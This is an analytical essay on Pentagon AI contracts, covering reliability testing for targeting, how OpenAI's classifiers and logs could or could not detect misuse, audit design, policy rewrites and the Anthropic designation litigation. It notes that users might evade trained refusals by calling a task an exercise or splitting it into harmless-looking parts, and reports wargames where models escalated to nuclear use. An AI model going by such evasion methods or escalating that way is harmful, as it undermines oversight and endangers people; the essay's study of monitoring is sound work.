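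When a supplier replaces the model, the new version has no trial results of its own. Testers can check whether some of the earlier results still apply by replaying recorded inputs through both versions. If the outputs match in every case, the earlier results are still good evidence for the conditions in the recordings. A match is much weaker evidence if engineers used the same recordings to tune the new version, so testers should withhold some recordings from the supplier.

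Cloud services make this a practical problem because suppliers can update them often. An update to OpenAI's classifiers could also make a tested system refuse a request it used to accept. A contract can freeze the tested version and set the missing pass mark:

> Before the Department uses the Model to select or engage targets, a test organisation independent of the programme will show, with 95 percent confidence, that the system attacks a wrong target in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements in each environment listed in Schedule B. A change to the Model, its instructions or its safeguards suspends this use until that organisation has repeated every test the change could affect.

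An urgent security fix would also suspend the use, so the Department would want the right to go back to the previous version while testing continues.

### Whether frontier models are too unreliable

Recent evidence supports Anthropic's claim about reliability, at least for a model that would interpret images and choose targets unsupervised.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 percent when a model had to answer a question and its close variants correctly on every try. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text.

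An error rate of 2 to 4 percent is 20 to 40 times the 1 in 1,000 in the example above. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong. But the test had no enemy trying to deceive the models. The test is also too short to prove the reliability a weapon needs, since even a perfect score on 544 independent questions would rule out only error rates above about 1 in 180.

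Studies of military decisions have found similar inconsistency. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) repeatedly gave five language models the same simulated crisis and measured how far their written recommendations differed in meaning. All five were inconsistent. For most, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could cause more variation than the randomness in how models generate text.

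*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts in a wargame about a fictional US-China crisis. The models broadly agreed with the human teams but could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected the models significantly.

The concern remains with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a deadline but escalated sharply in games with one. This change matters more to a tester than the 95 percent figure, because a model that passed every trial without a deadline might behave differently with one.

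These wargames are indirect evidence about how a model would perform in a weapon. The models played heads of state in fictional scenarios, and a model that is reckless in that role might still recognise a tank correctly. None of the three studies measured how often a model picks the wrong target from sensor data, which is the figure needed for a contract. Newer models have since overtaken all those tested, so a supplier that relies on this evidence should repeat the tests on the model it is selling.

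### Human error and simpler seekers

People make mistakes too, as the West Point cadets and the crew of the USS Vincennes did, so a fair test compares the machine with the crew it would replace. If the machine makes fewer such mistakes than people do in the same conditions, refusing to use it could lead to more deaths.

Comparing the machine with human crews also makes the test much shorter. If crews attack the wrong target in 2 percent of engagements, 149 trials without failure are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the machine does better. Testers would have to measure the human rate on the same cases, with the same time and information. Otherwise the Department could justify a poor machine by comparing it with exhausted or badly equipped people.

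Human crews and autonomous drones can have the same average error rate but pose different risks. Five hundred crews will rarely all make the same mistake on the same morning because their habits differ, but a decoy that fools one of five hundred drones running the same model will probably fool the rest, since they share its flaws. A machine's error rate should therefore have to be clearly lower than the human rate, or commanders should limit how many weapons depend on the same software at once.

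The evidence against language models also has little bearing on the narrow software in most existing weapons. A radar seeker has few possible outputs, and engineers can run it through millions of simulated cases. Such a system can still go wrong, as the Patriot launchers did in 2003, but testers can describe what it should do in every state. Anthropic's argument is therefore a reason to keep general-purpose models out of target selection for now, but not to ban every autonomous weapon.

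In some designs, a language model would plan the route and a narrow seeker would identify the target. Testing the seeker alone would not be enough, because the model's route determines where the seeker searches and could take it somewhere it was never tested. Testers would have to test the two together, including cases where the model sends the drone to the wrong valley.

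## Checking how a model is used after delivery

Testing can show how well a system performs, but not whether a unit later uses it for something the contract forbids. When OpenAI announced its agreement, it wrote that the way it deploys its models would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

Taken literally, this means that OpenAI would learn of a breach without relying on what the Department tells it. That is a much stronger claim than that its safeguards make a breach less likely. The company cites cloud hosting, classifiers that it runs and updates, models it has trained for safety, and its own security-cleared staff.

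### What each safeguard can detect

With cloud hosting, every request passes through a central service, which can record the account, the time, the text or image submitted, and the model's answer. A supplier can use these records to check for breaches of the contract only if it has access to them, and on a classified network that probably means having security-cleared staff inside it.

Anthropic's experience suggests that hosting alone gives a supplier very little ability to check how its model is used. Claude ran on partner companies' platforms, and Anthropic could not see how the Department used it. The company also could not operate or read the monitoring software around its deployed models, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its appeal against the supply chain risk designation.

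OpenAI runs its own safety stack, so it may see much more of how its model is used. But the contract text it published does not specify who operates the servers, who may read the logs or how long anyone has to keep them. The Department controls its classified networks and could presumably shut OpenAI's staff out of the logs. OpenAI could stop the service in response, unless someone else holds a working copy of the model inside the network.

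Classifiers can check each request and answer. They should catch an explicit instruction, such as one telling the model to pick a truck and send its coordinates to an armed drone. They cannot check what another program does with the answer.

OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its classifiers, whereas Google reportedly agreed to adjust its filters when the government asks. The two companies may still host their models in similar ways. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* quotes Google describing its arrangement as "API access to our commercial models", which normally means that customers send requests to a service the supplier runs. Even OpenAI's discretion is probably limited in practice, because the Department can delay any software update before it enters a classified network.

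Trained refusals can prevent a breach, but they don't verify compliance. OpenAI learns that the model declined a request only if someone records the refusal and lets the company see the record. The model also sees only the conversation, so a user may be able to avoid a refusal by calling the task an exercise or dividing it into parts that look harmless. Nobody can turn off a trained refusal with a simple setting, but a supplier can train a new version that refuses less, which is why the disputed phrase about "minimal refusal rates" in OpenAI's contract documents matters.

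The cleared engineers are the only safeguard that could reveal the whole chain from request to weapon. An engineer who connects the model to a unit's software learns whether its answers go to an analyst's screen or to a drone. But OpenAI describes these engineers as "helping the government", which is different from inspecting it. It also says its safety researchers will be "in the loop", but does not specify whether they can approve or stop anything.

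The Department decides which sites and programmes OpenAI's engineers have access to. Secrecy rules would also bar an engineer from describing a classified strike to an executive who lacks the right clearance, so the people who decide whether to end the contract might never hear about a breach. A contract can reduce this risk by naming cleared executives who may receive reports of breaches.

### Why a request does not reveal its use

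A model can receive the same input and give the same answer whether its output informs an analyst or directs a weapon. For example, it might be asked to rank six vehicles in a photograph of a road by how likely each is to be a missile launcher. An analyst might use the ranking in an intelligence report, or a program might send the position of the first vehicle on the list to a drone, which attacks it without anyone's approval.

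Proving a breach requires knowing which software received the model's answer, what order went to the drone and whether anyone approved that order. The supplier normally sees none of this. A better classifier would not help, because it must give identical requests the same score, so it cannot flag a prohibited use without also flagging a permitted use that sends the same request.

Requests that arrive at regular intervals probably come from a machine, but they are only weak evidence that a weapon acts on the model's answers. A drone might send a picture exactly every ten seconds, which no human analyst would do, but so might a program that counts traffic for a surveillance report.

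Some breaches of OpenAI's other red lines are easier for the supplier to detect than others. A request to combine the location records of named people in Ohio contains much of the evidence of domestic surveillance. The supplier learns far less from a request to score a contractor's reliability, because it cannot tell whether an official considers the score or a gate acts on it automatically.

The contract's sentence on weapons is harder to check than the red line. To check the red line, OpenAI would need to know whether its model chose a target for an autonomous weapon. For the contract, it would also need to know whether law or policy required human control of that weapon. The answer may be in a classified approval document, so OpenAI might not be able to tell whether the Department had broken the contract even if it watched the whole strike.

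A contract could make use easier for the supplier to check by requiring a separate account for each application. For each account, the Department would declare which system receives the model's answers and whether a person must approve them before the system acts on them. The supplier would then only have to look for use that did not fit the declaration, such as requests whose timing suggests that a machine sent them, from an account registered to human analysts. The supplier still could not confirm that a declaration was true, but a mismatch would give it a specific reason to question the Department.

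### A million requests a day

Rare breaches are hard to find even when they look different from ordinary requests. Suppose the Department sends a million requests a day, ten of them breaches, and a classifier catches 95 percent of breaches and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. It would flag about 1,000 legitimate requests a day along with nine or ten breaches, so only about 1 in 100 flagged requests would be a breach.

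It will catch an average of 9.5 breaches a day and also raise about 1,000 false alarms. The probability that any one alarm is real is:

9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.0094, or just under 1 percent

Cleared staff have to sort these alarms because the requests are classified. Sorting about 1,010 alarms a day at five minutes each would take 84 hours, which would require 11 people on eight-hour shifts each day, including weekends. The classifier would still miss about 15 breaches a month.

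The supplier can set the classifier to flag fewer requests, but it will then miss more breaches. The second and third settings below are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

| Breaches caught | Legitimate requests wrongly flagged | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 60% | 0.001% | 6 | 10 | 38% |

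Reviewers make mistakes too, especially if they see only the request and the answer. If they wrongly confirmed one false alarm in ten at the first setting, they would accuse the Department of about 100 breaches a day that never happened. They need to be able to ask the unit what it did with the answer, but then the check depends on the Department's cooperation and is no longer independent.

The supplier also has to decide what happens when the classifier flags a request. If the classifier blocks every request it flags, it will stop about 1,000 legitimate requests a day, some of them possibly during combat. If it only records them for review, a strike may be over before anyone reads the record. Recording is the safer default for most requests, with automatic blocking only for the few that unmistakably breach the contract.

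A month without a confirmed alarm would be reassuring about breaches that the classifier can recognise, but it would provide almost no evidence about the vehicle-ranking example, because that request looks the same whether or not it leads to a breach. OpenAI's claim to "independently verify" its red lines is therefore too strong, at least for autonomous weapons. On the published evidence, OpenAI can detect some breaches and make others more difficult.

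### The dispute over supplier access

A supplier needs access to its model to check how it is used, and the Department has treated that access as a danger in itself. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in his memorandum supporting the case against the company that it could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He warned that the Department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

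Anthropic replied that it can influence Claude only before the Department deploys it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had not rebutted the company's evidence. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software but has to train a new model to replace it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was distrust of the company.

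The federal appeals court in Washington, which reviewed a designation under a different law, gave more weight to the new versions that replace a delivered model. Its opinion said the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The Department needs new versions, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to prevent uses the Department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

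The courts' factual findings are compatible, because a supplier can have no control over the version of a model in use but a great deal over the next one. The Department's tests of each new version reduce the risk from that control but don't remove it, because they would probably miss a hidden restriction that affected very few requests. This risk applies to any supplier's model, so it does not explain why Anthropic would be more dangerous than its competitors.

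At the appeal hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that a government that distrusts a model can decline to do business with the company, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Declining would address the Department's fear about future versions, but the Department would still have to replace the Claude models already in its systems.

The appeals court's reasoning could count against OpenAI. The majority held that a supplier can be a supply chain risk without a bad motive, and that what matters is what it does to the product. OpenAI says it can update its classifiers while the Department is using its models, which is more control than Anthropic had over a deployed version of Claude. OpenAI's best protection is that it disclosed this arrangement and, by its own account, the Department agreed to it. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson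 warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court's record in similar disputes makes a rehearing likely.

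A drafter can meet much of the Department's concern by separating the supplier's power to monitor use of the model from its power to block requests. OpenAI claims to have both powers, while Anthropic had neither. A contract could instead let the supplier's cleared staff read alarms on the Department's network, but require a named Department official to agree before anyone blocks a category of requests. The supplier would give up some protection, but its access would be harder to describe as a veto.

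### Checks that do not depend on the supplier

Proving a breach of the weapons limit requires both the model's records and the weapon's. People inside the government, or outsiders with security clearance, are better placed than a supplier to obtain them.

| Check | What it could prove | What already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Department's inspector general | Whether a model chose a particular target and whether anyone approved it | The office, with broad legal access to the Department's records |
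| Reports to Congress | What the Department says it has approved, waived or fielded | Required notices of waivers and reports on autonomous weapons |
| Tamper-evident log of target selection | That nobody altered an entry after the event | The technique, but OpenAI's published terms do not require its use |
| Audit by cleared outsiders | How many strikes in a sample lacked approval | Suitable auditors, but OpenAI's published terms give them no role |

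The inspector general can demand documents and interview staff without the supplier's help. The office could, for example, request the risk scores recorded around Claude Gov, if the Department has kept them. But the Secretary of Defense can lawfully stop an audit that requires sensitive operational plans or intelligence, if he judges this necessary for national security. The inspector general must then inform Congress. The president can also dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025.

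Reports to Congress cover the weapons more than the models. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and a separate law requires the Department to give notice when it waives the senior review. A model in a data centre that picks targets for an ordinary missile might not appear in either the reports or the notices. The reports also give the Department's own account, though members of Congress can question officials about it and ask GAO, which audits agencies for them, to investigate.

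A tamper-evident log makes later changes to a record detectable. The software puts each entry through a mathematical function that produces a short code, called a hash, and includes the previous entry's hash in the calculation:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

If someone changes entry 40 in the log, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The Department could give the supplier only the latest hash each hour, which would reveal nothing useful about the targets. An auditor who later received the full log could recalculate the hashes and compare them with the supplier's copies, and a mismatch would show that someone had altered the log.

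The log could be false or incomplete, because a unit could record an approval that nobody gave or leave out a strike. The military has to account for the missiles and drones it uses, so auditors should start with those records, pick a strike, and trace it back to the person who approved the target. If the log has no entry for that strike, something is wrong. Starting with strikes also saves auditors from searching through the million daily requests, nearly all of which have nothing to do with a strike.

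Auditors can check a fairly small sample of strikes. Suppose a campaign includes 5,500 strikes, roughly the number of targets US forces had reported striking in Iran by 11 March, and 1 percent of them lacked the required approval. Auditors who examined 299 strikes at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that lacked approval. If only ten strikes in the campaign lacked approval, the chance would fall to about 43 percent. Random sampling is therefore a good way to expose a routine practice, but it can easily miss an isolated breach, which a report from someone in the unit is more likely to reveal.

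GAO and federally funded research centres such as RAND and MITRE have auditors with security clearances. GAO's October audit of the Department's AI programme relied partly on questioning ten parts of the Department about their own projects. An audit of target selection would need direct access to the records.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a paper on international AI agreements, argues that military systems need verification by several parties because current AI commitments focus on self-verification. OpenAI's classifiers and the Department's internal reviews are both forms of self-verification. The paper also proposes monitoring the computing power that countries use to develop military AI, but this would not help much in checking a contract limit on use, because ranking six vehicles takes the same computing power for an intelligence report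 as for a strike.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that technical checks can handle rules expressible as measurable properties of models, data or code. "Do not train on weapons data" is such a rule, although the paper notes that small models may be enough for narrow military tasks. Compliance with "Do not direct an autonomous weapon" depends mainly on what happens outside the model. For hard-to-measure rules, the paper's point that whistleblower programmes have "wide applicability" is more useful. A contract could guarantee that OpenAI's cleared engineers may report a suspected breach to the inspector general without losing site access.

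Physical inspection is also possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspections of military production sites could be feasible within two to four years, though lack of political will and privacy concerns would likely be large barriers. Those barriers should be lower between the Department and an American auditor than between rival countries, because the auditor can hold a US clearance and be prosecuted for leaks. Inspecting a drone factory would still reveal little about a cloud model that someone connects to the drone later.

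A contract could combine the log with an outside audit:

> The Department will keep a tamper-evident record of each target or search area that the Model's output proposes, ranks or selects, the person who approved it and any weapon used. Every three months, cleared auditors independent of both parties will check a random sample of strikes against this record. They will tell the Supplier how many strikes they examined and how many lacked the approval this contract requires.

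The supplier would receive two numbers and no operational details. The Department might still refuse to let auditors into its most secret programmes, where an unapproved use would be easiest to hide. If so, the auditors should at least report what share of strikes they could not sample.

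## Handling a change of policy or a breach

The Department can gain new freedom under a contract without breaching it, because some of the contract's limits depend on policy that the Department can rewrite. President Trump ordered such a rewrite about three months after OpenAI signed.

### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, required the Secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. It did not specify what to change, but the update has to account for rapid advances in AI, ensure "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and fit the administration's wider policy on AI. Officials could use that policy's commitment to "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" to justify a shorter senior review, or its call for rigorous testing to defend the current rules.

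Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned clients that the rewrite might radically change the American approach to AI in war. But Michael Horowitz, whose office wrote the 2023 version, told NOTUS he expected the military to put reliability first regardless of the new wording.

On 12 June Senator Ruben Gallego sent Hegseth six questions and asked for answers within two weeks. According to the letter published by Senator Gallego's office, he wanted to know:

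- how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations
- whether adversaries might use incidents with autonomous weapons to cost the United States its bases and overflight rights in allied countries
- how the Department would balance speed against the risk of enemies manipulating the weapons
- what would protect civilians in host countries
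- whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory
- which staff were working on civilian harm

The part about targeting recommendations matters most for language models, because the 2023 directive probably does not cover a model that only recommends targets. About a week after sending the letter, Gallego told NOTUS that he had heard nothing back.

A Department official told NOTUS in a statement that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This misdescribes the directive, which has no such requirement. But OpenAI could quote the statement in a dispute as evidence that the Department believes its policy requires human control. It would be weak evidence, because a press statement is not a policy.

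The update was due by 3 September, but no revised directive had become public by early December. An unpublished one may exist, since the Department approved its new targeting doctrine in April without publishing it, and the June memorandum also called for a classified annex. A drafter should work from the 2023 text but ask the Department to confirm in writing that it is still in force.

The organisation that applies the directive is changing too. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wants it running by 1 October 2027, but the command needs legislation. A memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 31 December for talks with Congress about the command's purchasing powers (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).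 According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

Under the 2023 directive, the military departments test weapons and review their legality, while combatant commanders use them. The new command might do some of both, and the officials rewriting the directive would then have to decide who checks the command's work. A contract that gives a task to a named official should also cover whoever takes over that official's duties.

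### Citing a rule by date or as amended

A contract can refer to a rule as it stood on a certain date, or to the rule "as amended", meaning whatever version is in force when someone applies it. The choice matters more if the rule changes often. Directive 3000.09 went more than ten years between its two main versions, but it now has to be reviewed annually, so it could change several times during a five-year contract.

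| Reference in the contract | If the Department loosens the rule | If the Department tightens the rule | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version of a given date | The old limit stays | The contract misses the improvement | Units have to follow two sets of rules |
| The current version | The limit loosens too | The limit tightens too | One party can rewrite the limit alone |
| Both versions must allow the use | The old limit stays | The limit tightens too | The Department bears all the risk of change |
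| The current version, with notice and a right to leave | The limit loosens, but the supplier can go | The limit tightens too | Leaving may be costly |

The Department has a fair argument for using the current version of the directive. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology may be out of date after six months. A dated reference would also require a commander to apply the 2023 directive to weapons that use one supplier's model and a later directive to all the others. Mistakes would be likely, especially if several suppliers had signed in different years.

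A supplier can answer that it agreed to a particular limit at a particular price. Companies do not usually let a customer change one term of a deal without asking.

Dated references can also leave out later changes that the supplier would want. For example, if the update extended the senior review to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps, a contract tied to the 2023 version would not include that requirement.

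### Whether OpenAI's contract is frozen

In answer to a question about the government changing its policies, OpenAI wrote that its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", and that use of its systems must still meet those standards even if the laws or policies change.

The published wording supports this for one document, Directive 3000.09, which the sentence on testing cites with its date, 25 January 2023. The sentence that limits autonomous weapons gives no date and applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

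That phrase most naturally refers to the policy in force when someone uses the model, because it covers future cases and applies what policy requires in each of them. The next sentence supports this reading, because it shows that the parties clearly knew how to tie a reference to a date, and they did so only there.

OpenAI has a reasonable counterargument. Courts often interpret a contract in light of the law in force when the parties signed it, and do not assume that later changes in the law become part of it. OpenAI also published its explanation within a day of the agreement, and the Department is not known to have contradicted it. But the explanation is one party's account, and it would carry little weight if the contract's wording suggested otherwise. An unpublished definition of "Department policy" could settle the question in either side's favour.

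The surveillance paragraph has a similar problem. It cites the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but the contract does not specify which version of each law applies. The years are part of the laws' names, and Congress has amended both many times. The paragraph also refers to "applicable" Department directives, which suggests the current ones.

### What a looser directive would change

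Suppose the Department issues a new directive in March 2027. It allows a commander to switch on a drone's autonomous mode against equipment without a senior review, and it makes simulation alone enough testing. It also requires a person to approve every target that an AI system recommends, which is stricter than the present rule.

| Change | If OpenAI's contract follows current policy | If it is frozen at signing | Better reading of the published words |
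|---|---|---|---|
| Commander can switch on the autonomous mode | The model may choose targets once the commander agrees | The weapon needs a senior review first | Follows current policy |
| Simulation is enough | The Department can skip live tests | Testing must meet the 2023 standard | Frozen, if the sentence creates a duty at all |
| A person must approve each recommended target | The model may not take over the approval | No such limit | Follows current policy |

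Suppose the Department has approved a drone only for use with an operator choosing each target. On the most convincing reading of the contract today, policy requires human control of that drone, so OpenAI's model may not choose its targets. The day after the new directive takes effect, a commander switches on the drone's autonomous mode. Policy no longer requires an operator to choose the targets, so the contract's restriction no longer applies and the model may choose them. The contract has not changed, and nobody was required to tell OpenAI.

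If OpenAI is right and the contract freezes the standard that existed on the day of signing, the protection is still limited, because the 2023 directive does not ban autonomous weapons. The frozen rule would only restore the senior review. Once three officials had approved the drone, the model could still choose its targets.

The testing sentence raises a different difficulty. It attributes the testing duty to the 2023 directive, and once the Department has cancelled that directive, its lawyers could argue that the duty went with it. OpenAI would reply that the date is there to prevent exactly this. OpenAI has the better of that argument, but a drafter can avoid it:

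> "Directive 3000.09" means the version of 25 January 2023. If the Department amends or replaces it, the Department may use the Model in a weapon system only where both the 2023 version and the new version allow that use. Officials who take over a duty under the 2023 version may perform it. The Department will give the Supplier's cleared representatives any new version 60 days before relying on it.

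The Department would probably resist the requirement that both versions allow the use. The notice provision is the part most worth keeping, because without it a supplier may not find out that the limit has changed.

### A policy change aimed at the safeguards

The June memorandum may affect OpenAI more through its requirements for suppliers than through the directive. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company is able to prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval.

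OpenAI's classifiers can block a request, which looks like a capability to prevent use. If the words about knowledge and approval apply to the whole list, the government's agreement to the classifiers makes OpenAI's arrangement acceptable. But those words are next to "materially modify", and the more natural reading is that they qualify only that item. The ban on preventing use would then have no exception for safeguards the government has approved.

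The memorandum does not change a signed contract by itself. The Department would have to negotiate an amendment, or end the agreement and offer a new one. It can still apply pressure by using the memorandum's instruction to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. That instruction also covers subcontractors. An agency that needs the company can grant a waiver of up to a year, but must report it to the White House within 30 days.

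A single blocked request is not a repeated pattern. The instruction also applies only as far as the law permits, and a supplier that does what its contract allows is not in default. An agency could still end the contract without alleging fault.

### What happens after a suspected breach

Imagine that a cleared OpenAI engineer discovers that a unit's software has been sending the model's choice of vehicles straight to armed drones. Nobody approves the targets. Roughly the following would happen:

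1. The engineer tells someone at OpenAI with the right clearance, if there is such a person.
2. OpenAI tries to find out whether policy required human control of those drones. The approval document that would settle this belongs to the Department.
3. OpenAI writes to the official who has authority to bind the government, known as the agreements officer in an other transaction and the contracting officer in an ordinary procurement. The unit's commander usually has no such authority.
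4. That official consults the Department's lawyers and replies. The first ruling on whether the Department broke its promise therefore comes from the Department.
5. OpenAI accepts the answer, disputes it, or stops providing the service.

The drones may go on attacking through all of this, unless the Department disconnects the model or OpenAI blocks the requests.

OpenAI has publicly described only the last step, termination. Asked what happens if the government violates the terms, it answered, "As with any contract, we could terminate it if the counterparty violates the terms." It added that it did not expect this to happen.

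Under most federal procurement contracts, a supplier with a complaint submits a claim to the contracting officer, who normally has 60 days to decide it or to name a date for the decision. The supplier can then appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year. Meanwhile, the standard disputes clause requires the supplier to keep working. The basic version of the clause applies this duty to disputes that the contract's own terms can resolve, which leaves some room to stop work over a serious breach by the government. Agencies that need work to continue without interruption use a longer version, which also covers claims of breach.

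The government, by contrast, can end an ordinary contract whenever that suits it (termination for convenience). It then pays the supplier for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the profit expected on the remaining work. Courts seldom interfere unless officials acted in bad faith.

| | Ordinary procurement contract | Other transaction |
|---|---|---|
| First decision on a dispute | Contracting officer | Whoever the agreement names |
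| Must the supplier keep working? | Usually | Only if the agreement requires it |
| Can the supplier end it over a breach? | Rarely, and at its own risk | Yes, if it negotiated the right, and otherwise uncertain |
| Can the government end it without fault? | Yes | Usually, because agencies normally insist on it |

OpenAI's agreement is probably an other transaction, so it may well contain the termination right the company describes. OpenAI has not published the clause, so outsiders cannot tell whether it requires notice, time to remedy a breach, or continued service in the meantime.

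Even a clear right to end the service would be risky to use. If OpenAI used it and a court later found that the Department had not broken the contract, OpenAI would itself be in breach and might owe the cost of a replacement. OpenAI would have to judge, on partial evidence, whether the Department had broken a clause whose meaning is in doubt.

### Why a court could do little

If a supplier sued over the drones, the Court of Federal Claims could award it money but could almost never order the government to keep its contractual promise. The money would compensate the supplier only for its own loss, and a supplier that has received its full fee may be unable to prove any loss, whatever happened to the people the drones attacked.

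Copyright law doesn't offer a way round this. A supplier might claim that the Department was using its software outside the licence, but federal law limits a copyright owner to compensation when the government is the infringer.

Secrecy could stop the case altogether. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two companies and the Navy disputed the cancellation of a stealth aircraft contract. The companies' defence depended on military secrets that no court could hear, so the Supreme Court left both sides where they stood when they came to court. A supplier whose evidence concerned a classified strike could end up in the same position after years of litigation, while the disputed use of its AI continued.

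The remedy therefore has to be in the contract, and it has to work quickly without a judge. It should also be smaller than termination, which would cut off thousands of analysts because of one unit's software:

> If the Supplier reports a suspected breach, the Department will disconnect the Model from the weapon system concerned within 24 hours. A named commander may delay this for up to 72 hours if disconnection would endanger lives, and will record the reason. All other service continues. A neutral third party with security clearance, chosen by both parties, will decide within 15 days whether a breach occurred. After two confirmed breaches in a year, the Supplier may end this agreement on 180 days' notice.

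Under this clause, the Department disconnects the model itself, so the supplier needs no power to disable anything and the clause fits the June memorandum. The weak point is the role of the neutral third party, because agencies seldom agree to binding arbitration and the Department might accept only a recommendation. A written recommendation that said the Department had broken its contract would still be awkward to ignore, particularly if the contract required a copy to be sent to the inspector general.

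### The designation of Anthropic

When the Department excluded Anthropic, the company had only declined to change a contract term and had not accused the Department of any breach. This is the best evidence of what a supplier risks by insisting on a limit.

Trump's order of 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology gave agencies that relied on it, like the Department, six months to phase it out. He wrote that he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make the company comply if it was not helpful during that time. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and that Anthropic would have to keep supplying the Department for up to six months. That last condition is relevant to any supplier that expects to be able to stop work immediately, although Dario Amodei had already offered repeatedly to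 help the Department move to another vendor.

The formal designation followed on 3 March and rested on two statutes.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Congress's concern in 2010 about attacks through foreign-made technology | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Reach | The Department's national security systems | Potentially all federal contracts |
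| Court that reviewed its use | US District Court for the Northern District of California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result so far | Unlawful | Upheld, with a request for rehearing pending |

The legal site Lawfare, which described the second statute's reach, knew of only one earlier public use of either power, in September 2025. In practice, the Department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to put the ban into contracts with other defence companies.

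Neither statute clearly allows what Hegseth announced. Anthropic said the same day that a designation under section 3252 could affect only the use of Claude on Department contracts, and that a defence company could keep using it in work for other customers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that the section does not let the Secretary order contractors to drop a supplier altogether. By then the government was describing the legal effect more narrowly, as excluding Anthropic from purchases for national security systems.

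The announcement hurt Anthropic's business before anyone had settled what it meant. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that it could lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the full restrictions stood. The estimate was its own, but the government did not dispute that contractors had begun looking for ways to drop Claude.

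### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which the president can require companies to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of others, so no court has decided whether using the Act would have worked.

Anthropic would have had a respectable defence. Under the rules for these orders, a company may generally refuse one if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The Department could have replied that the terms were negotiable, because Anthropic had already relaxed the policy for military customers. It could also have said that it wanted the same Claude it was already using, with two sentences removed from the agreement.

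The same threat against OpenAI would pose a harder problem for the government. OpenAI's limits depend partly on trained refusals and classifiers, so an order to supply a model without them would require the company to build something it says it does not provide. Technical safeguards may therefore be harder to remove by compulsion than a written promise, though they are more open to the complaint about vetoes.

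### The court rulings so far

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two statutes send challenges to different places.

In California, the district court blocked the measures on 26 March while it considered the case. The order left the Department free to choose other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal. On 27 August the court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. It also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in section 3252, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system.

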